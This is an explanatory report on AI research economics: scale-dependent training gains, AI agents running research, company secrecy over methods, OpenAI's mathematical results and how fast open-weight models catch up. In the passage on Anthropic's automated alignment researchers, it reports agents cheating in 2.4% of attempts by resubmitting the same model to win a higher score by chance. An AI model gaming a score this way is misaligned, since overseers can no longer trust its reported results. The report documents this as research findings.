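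They identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. The two approaches work about equally well for small models, but the gap widens as compute budgets grow.

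Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of training compute typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a gain of 352 times, the Chinchilla recipe for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the fair way to measure each change's share. The first two changes, which are the scale-dependent ones, together give a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress over the whole period might be only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware.

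The direction of this result seems more certain than the 88% figure, which depends on extrapolating from models that would fit on a phone to computing budgets many thousands of times larger. Few people have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs, and better ones might narrow the gap. When the researchers varied the difference in scaling between the two networks by 25% in each direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the researchers' total falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which they attribute to things they could not measure well, such as better data.

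An invented example shows what scale dependence means for a small group. Suppose somebody finds a method whose gain is

f(C) = (C/10¹⁷)^0.2.

The method makes no difference at 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one person can reach with a rented chip, it gives a 2.5-fold gain in compute efficiency. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of a frontier training run, the gain is about 40-fold. At $3 per chip-hour, the method would save its inventor about $12 on the 10¹⁹ FLOP run and a frontier developer about $20 million on the 10²⁵ FLOP run.

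The inventor would have trouble proving this. Runs at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would show gains of 1, 1.6 and 2.5. With a true exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the gains would be 1, 1.3 and 1.6. Careless tuning of the old method could easily produce a difference of that size, yet at 10²⁵ FLOP an exponent of 0.1 would give a gain of 6 and an exponent of 0.2 a gain of 40. A sceptic would reasonably ask for a test at 10²³ FLOP, where one run would cost about $200,000 and a fair comparison takes several. Below 10¹⁷ FLOP the method does worse than the old one, so a student with a single gaming card might try it and give up. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that limited compute prevents people from discovering efficient methods as well as from using them.

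Even with proof, the inventor would get little of the benefit, because most of the savings go to whoever can afford a training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. The inventor can publish and hope that a large developer tries the method, as Moonshot did with Muon, or take the idea to a company that has the chips.

Still, the transformer was the most valuable innovation in this account and took among the least compute to develop. It avoided the problem because it was already far better than its rivals at the scale of its first experiments. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that its gain over LSTMs was a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is too large to be explained by bad tuning. The Chinchilla recipe had no such early advantage, and DeepMind needed about 2,600 times as much compute to establish it as Google had needed for the transformer. A small group can therefore still make a major discovery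 if the benefit is obvious in small experiments, but not if it appears only in large models.

### What AI agents add

A team with few chips usually has few people too. An *AI agent* is a language model that can use a computer, so it can write code, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. It can work this way for hours or days without help. In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program that uses an agent to try to improve how a language model is trained. A person writes the instructions in an ordinary text file. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model has improved. It can run about twelve experiments an hour.

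Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In another run, on eight H100s, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to posts by Karpathy that Garry's List quotes. The newsletter writer adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a 10.5-hour session on a single H100, which would cost about $30 in rental fees. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the number of examples that the model processes between adjustments. The agent also found that one group of weights had no safeguard against growing too large, which skilled people had overlooked for months.

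These finds are useful, but none is an advance on the scale of the transformer. The five-minute limit also makes it very hard for the agent to detect methods whose benefits depend on scale. In five minutes an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that scale, the invented method above would show a gain of only 4%, which an agent might well dismiss as noise.

AI agents have also entered the GPT-2 speed contest in which Muon first appeared. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records set there between May 2024 and March 2026. Four of them list an AI agent as co-author alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, meaning they tuned settings or adapted known ideas. One agent did find that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against drawing strong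 conclusions from these four records, since most recent human entries were no deeper and nobody has disclosed how many of the agents' attempts failed or how much people guided them. Shallow and moderate changes can still add up, and METR attributes most of the contest's 31-fold speed-up to them.

In all these cases the agent can judge its success by a numerical score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each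 question, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and separate credits for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom the organisers had polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. One human reviewer complained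 of "a huge leap" from a few failed tests to the conclusion that nothing could work.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra, so the result describes the middle of 2026 and may not last. It is also encouraging for small teams, because each agent did a week's engineering using only a little over $1,000 of its model budget. A researcher who has a good question and checks every day that the agent is still working on it could now get much more done alone.

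Anthropic's experiments show how well agents can do research when their results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including lying under pressure and flattering the user. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100, and shared the result with the others. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions, and a separate program rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

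The agents found methods that helped with all ten problems. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own.

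The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, but a small team that leaves an agent running overnight has to catch the cheating itself. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars for chips. Anthropic reported that its agents also outperformed human researchers in an earlier project on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

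### Whether cheap labour narrows the gap

Agents make research cheaper for everybody, but large laboratories are better placed to use them. An hour of work by a researcher paid $150 an hour costs as much as 50 hours on an H100, whereas an agent costs about as much per hour as the chip it uses. With agents, the number of experiments a team can run therefore depends mainly on how many chips it has. A university group with four chips can keep about four agents busy, while a frontier developer can run thousands. The developer can also test the most promising ideas at the scale needed to show a method's real value, which remains expensive even with agents.

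The laboratories can also use models that nobody else has. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, as Kirgis and colleagues note. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours, and the best set closed 65% of the gap on a test of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This comparison covers only the ten problems the agent worked on. An outsider could not have run this experiment, because Anthropic does not hand out unfinished models.

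Agents probably widen the laboratories' lead wherever a score can guide the search, even though they also let a small team do work it lacked the resources for two years ago. Nobody has measured the net effect directly. The lead should matter less for questions without a score, because the agents struggled with those through poor judgement about what to try and when to start again. Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on Opus 4.8 finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have prevented the two rejections.

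## Why do AI researchers publish, and how far have companies stopped?

Barnett had no data on the methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. This gap would have mattered much less ten years ago, because company researchers and academics then published in the same places and in much the same detail. The leading American developers have since stopped explaining how they build their best models, while universities and several Chinese developers still publish much as they did before.

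### How open publication became normal

In October 2001, forty editors of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, resigned in an open letter. The journal's publisher charged for access, and the editors wrote that journals should give everyone immediate access at a price that excludes no one. They supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which had started the year before. It was free to read online, and authors kept the copyright.

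Preprints made publication fast as well as free. The physicist Paul Ginsparg set up the preprint site arXiv in 1991 for his own field, and computer scientists joined later in the decade. Machine-learning researchers had a particular reason to use it, because they publish mainly at annual conferences and an author who missed a deadline would otherwise have to wait months. The International Conference on Learning Representations, which began in 2013, put submissions online for anyone to read and criticise while reviewers were still judging them.

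Authors took longer to share their code, and many still don't. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, found that the number of NeurIPS papers mentioning GitHub rose between 2019 and 2024. They call this an imperfect measure, and many papers still mention no code. The conference also grew a great deal over those years, so the rise doesn't show that a larger share of authors released code.

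### From finished experiment to worldwide availability

A university researcher can make a finished result available worldwide within a few days. The times below are typical, and authors often skip or reorder the steps.

| Step | Usual time | Who checks, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | Days to weeks | Co-authors, for mistakes |
| Permission to publish | None at most universities; weeks to months at some companies | Managers, often for commercial value |
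| Posting a preprint | One or two working days | Volunteer moderators, for topic and scholarly form |
| Posting code | Minutes | Nobody beforehand |
| Conference review | About four months | A few anonymous reviewers, for correctness and novelty |
| Journal publication | Months to more than a year | Editors and reviewers, for the same things |

Nobody in this sequence is responsible for considering, before the paper is public, how a criminal could use it. University ethics boards mainly protect study participants, and experiments on training methods usually have none. Some conferences let reviewers raise ethical concerns, but by then the preprint may have been public for months.

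Journals are the last place results appear, and they matter least for how quickly results spread. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the system's methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American. An author can also announce a result without even a preprint. Hammersley's *Frontier models, transparency and trust* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a tweet during the 2026 World Cup final to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Other people had checked it within a day.

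### What authors and companies gain

Preprints are dated, so if two groups find the same method in the same month, the one that posts first usually gets the credit. That makes it risky to wait for peer review before posting. Credit brings citations, and universities look at papers and citations when they hire. A doctoral student who publishes nothing will struggle to find an academic job and has little to show a company either.

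Companies that wanted to hire such people had to let them publish. Even Apple, which had long kept its research secret, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. Beyond recruitment, though, a company gains little from explaining its methods. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, quoted by 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gets very little in return. The usual example is Google's 2017 transformer paper. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, as Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta told the same reporter.

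The Chinese developer DeepSeek has nevertheless published detailed reports along with its model weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, and that his company's real protection was its staff and what they had learned. He also said that publishing earned respect, which attracts good people.

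Companies that are behind also have less to lose by being open. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July 2026 that releasing weights made sense for a country in China's position, because models at that level posed few risks and the releases brought large geopolitical benefits. The day after the Kimi launch, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would continue its open-source strategy, and presented the country as a partner to others. By Transformer's reasoning, openness should end when Chinese models become dangerous. The newsletter expected it to end soon, citing a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models. By late November it had not ended, although Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.4.

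### The retreat

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, but it still described how it had built both models. It stopped doing so in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 included test scores and a long account of risks but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

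Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become extremely powerful. This safety argument seems sincere, but in the same interview Sutskever said that competition was, for the moment, the more important reason.

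Google changed its policy at about the same time, reportedly for commercial reasons. Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, says that from early 2023 Google's researchers could release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and its rivals could read them.

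In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its control over publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces some of the details. DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind responded that early decisions saved researchers from wasting effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

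Both sides could be right. A six-month delay is short for a journal but long in AI, and a company can publish hundreds of papers while withholding the few that would be most useful to competitors. Google has kept moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that it was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. The newspaper also found that most of the original AlphaFold authors had changed jobs within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

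**Commercial and safety motives.** Outsiders can't easily tell why a company has kept something secret, but what it holds back gives some indication. DeepMind's researchers said the company had held back evidence that its own model performs badly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Worry about misuse would be a reason to withhold instructions for a dangerous capability, but not evidence of poor performance. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, since a short delay might give OpenAI time to fix a flaw before attackers learned of it.

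Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, only to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare. Safety seems a better explanation than competition for that restriction. But deciding who can use a model is different from deciding whether to publish the method behind it. Competition explains nearly all the reported restrictions on publishing training methods, though companies sometimes add safety as a second reason.

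### How much companies disclosed in 2026

John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how science is done, tried to measure how much AI start-ups publish. His team looked at all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025, and counted papers on which a company employee was first or corresponding author. According to 许, they found 2,077 papers, including 688 preprints. More than half the companies had published none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more papers.

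These companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. That share understates their importance. The count excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, as well as the blog posts and technical reports on company websites where many start-ups now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims and build on them.

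Companies have become less open by that standard. *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (Anews, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models were the least transparent, and that their developers disclosed little about how they had trained them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside testers of their models could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets.

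OpenAI has become more open about how quickly its own research is speeding up. The LessWrong post *Research acceleration* collects comments from OpenAI staff on data the company released in September 2026. One staff member argues that, by default, only a few laboratories will see AI systems improving AI research, and asks other companies to publish similar figures. Such figures help the public and governments judge the pace of progress without revealing how a competitor could match it.

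### OpenAI's mathematical results

The most public dispute of 2026 was about mathematics. Unlike in the earlier cases, OpenAI released a great many results but withheld the system that produced them.

OpenAI had already published mathematical results from unreleased models in May and August. On 28 August it began training a new internal model, and on 8 September it announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof showed that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the work to 1 September. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it started the work, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after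 hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of the prize problems.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on closely related equations, with help from both companies' models. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI had built on their work before it was public and had pressed him not to credit Alpöge. OpenAI denied seeing the work. In the statement Willison quotes, it said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem and that the two sets of proofs differed significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

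By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the company was discussing how to tell mathematicians. It had approached several of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group can advise any AI company but has no power over its decisions.

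AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and to release any significant results they already had as soon as possible. For each result, it asked companies to disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. It also asked them to help pay for the work of understanding the proofs.

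On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. OpenAI thus disclosed how often the model failed, which few authors do, but it did not name the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* says the company also withheld the prompts, although thezvi quotes a line from the standard one. Only about 300 of the results came with a formal version that a computer could check, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts.

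OpenAI had followed the advice to release its results but not the advice to stop producing them. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected to both the research and the release. AHM (2026) called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In an earlier open letter, 25 leading mathematicians had complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. These critics mostly wanted slower and more careful publication.

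OpenAI tried something more gradual on 26 October, when it announced three further groups of results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes a different treatment for each:

- OpenAI published the mathematics outright, for anyone to explain.
- It published the computer science, a disproof of a widely held assumption about how hard some problems are, and asked a group of outside experts to write explanations.
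- It left the release of the physics to a committee of outside physicists.

The physics result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the 1,147-page proof was correct before releasing it. This caution had some basis, because Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge had found that the formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one. The formal version was probably still a valid solution, but it used a different argument, so it did not guarantee that the paper's proof was correct, as some people had assumed.

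On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the formal proof, about a million lines of code. It did not publish the written proof, which its members said they did not fully understand, and gave no reason for withholding it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Nobody has suggested that the proof is dangerous. OpenAI has said that mathematical discoveries may have a wide range of applications and that it is considering how to deploy the underlying abilities responsibly, which could be a safety reason for keeping the model private. But the model is also commercially valuable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used mathematics to advertise their models. OpenAI's statements do not show how much safety or commercial interest influences its decision to keep the model private.

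### What secrecy achieves, and what it costs

Like the release of GPT-3, the Navier–Stokes affair shows how little a competitor may need to learn. OpenAI says it saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before they released it. If so, hearing that someone had solved such a problem was enough to make OpenAI try, and it had a proof within a week.

Secrecy also does little to stop the spread of ideas that anyone can afford to test, because so many other people are publishing. Looped models, for example, spread without any recipe from OpenAI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that researchers in information and computer science, a category much wider than AI, published about 476,000 papers in 2019 and 819,000 in 2024. That is a rise of 72%, while no other field in the comparison grew by more than 35%.

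A company can keep a method secret for longer if the method helps only at large scale, because universities cannot afford the experiments that would reveal it. Other large developers are the most likely to rediscover such a method, and they can also hire people who know it. Secrecy therefore probably delays academics and small companies more than the rivals it is meant to stop, though nobody has measured either delay. Secrecy also does not necessarily slow the development of dangerous models. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, has said that research could speed up that development whether companies publish or not.

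When companies withhold research, outside researchers cannot check what a company says about its own model. Ioannidis, who in 2015 was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed research from the blood-testing company Theranos, asks how anyone can know that unpublished claims are true. Outsiders may also spend months on a method that a company tried and abandoned years ago. And they compete against company researchers who can use unreleased models. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports AGMAI's warning that this could create a two-tier system in mathematics.

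The affair may also make academics more secretive. Buckmaster told Business Insider, according to Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI's release had wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians. Some feared that they had contributed to the results by using AI tools on their unpublished ideas. He thought they might avoid those tools in future and talk less openly about their work.

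## How quickly do others reproduce an advance?

How long secrecy delays other people depends on what they are trying to reproduce. Someone who has read a paper can often repeat its method on a small model within days. Developers of open-weight models have recently needed about three to seven months to match the best closed models, depending on the measure. Getting the same performance from a home computer took six months to a year, according to a 2025 estimate.

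### From o1-preview to a $30 experiment

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Charts in the announcement showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not publish the training procedure, the data or the model's size, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users.

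Competitors learned from the charts that the approach worked and that more compute would improve it. They had to guess the rest, and some guessed badly. Many outside researchers suspected that OpenAI graded every step of the reasoning, or searched a tree of possible steps as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both ideas and later reported that neither had worked well. It succeeded with a simpler method, and had published the core of that method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

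DeepSeek calls the procedure GRPO, for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation).

Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive score and less likely to produce the others. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The questions must have answers that a program can check, but nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy.

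DeepSeek applied this to V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained, and the model's success rate on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Further training produced DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released its weights and a detailed paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. *Open-weight models*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1, the full version of OpenAI's model, at a thirtieth of the cost. Alibaba had released the weights of its first reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot published a method similar to DeepSeek's on the same day as R1. Three companies had therefore built reasoning models without OpenAI's recipe within little more than four months of o1-preview.

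DeepSeek later said R1's additional training cost $294,000. The final training run for V3 had cost about $5.6 million, so turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model accounted for only 5% of the total. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. DeepSeek denied deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

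Four days after R1 appeared, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released TinyZero. They took small Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba had published, and used reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's to teach them Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with three billion weights learned to propose a solution, check it and try again, while one with half a billion did not. The experiment cost less than $30. It reproduced the method but not R1's capability, because the model had learned only one kind of puzzle.

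The s1 project, by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions, trained a model to reason without reinforcement learning. The team collected 1,000 hard questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to imitate it. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. In scores compiled by Epoch AI for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the original Qwen model got 47%, s1 got 59.6%, and OpenAI's o1-mini, the smaller model released alongside o1-preview, got 60%. Eleven days later the team published a version trained on R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, which got 63.6%.

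| Project | Released | Days after o1-preview | Cost of the added training | What it started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | Undisclosed | Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | $294,000 | DeepSeek's own V3-Base |
| TinyZero | 24 January 2025 | 134 | Under $30 | Qwen2.5 |
| s1 | 31 January 2025 | 141 | About $20 | Qwen2.5 and Gemini's answers |

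The cheap projects depended heavily on the training Alibaba had already paid for in its Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little or nothing for Meta's Llama models. Much of the reward training therefore seems to have brought out abilities that Qwen already had.

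### Matching a closed model

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. It used to be long and uneven. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

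Epoch AI now measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and a lag of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

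The words "not significantly better" make a large difference to the measured lag. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag for 2026 grew from four months to six. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag of about seven months, because, according to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For someone waiting for a downloadable model as good as today's best, six or seven months is probably a better estimate than four.

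The lag in hacking ability is similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

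AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few such networks, and it did not try to get the most out of the open models. It also warns that the shorter lag does not indicate how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than their predecessors. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

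How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch, which combined several cyber benchmarks, placed the model six to seven months behind in October.

The newest overall estimate, in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one popular index, extended it to zero, and forecast that open models would catch up on that same day. He did not take the forecast very seriously, because when he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average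 lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

### What the lag leaves out

Open models can stay only a few months behind closed ones while the difference in ability grows. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. If closed models have improved sharply in the past three months, an open model can be 93 days behind and still be much weaker than the current leader. The lag measures the age of the closed model that the open one has matched, not how long open developers will need to match the newest one.

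Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, and Epoch can't include a model that nobody outside has tested. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index so developers cannot train on most of the test. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks.

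A model can also match another's scores without being as useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but judged by such work, open models became useful well over a year later than R1's scores suggested.

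### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation shortens the delay because a good answer contains more information than a mark of right or wrong. With reinforcement learning alone, a weak model has to produce correct reasoning by chance before training can strengthen it, whereas a strong model's answers supply that reasoning from the start. DeepSeek tried both methods on the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on the mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training to imitate R1's answers.

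DeepSeek published this distilled model and several smaller ones alongside R1. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that R1 needed several servers in a data centre, while some of the distilled versions could run on personal computers. R1's licence allowed anyone to train on its outputs, so other developers could make distilled versions too.

Other cases have been more contentious. In 2023 a Stanford group made Alpaca for less than $600 by training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms did not allow customers to use its outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had an interest in making the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not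 measure how much the companies' models gained from them.

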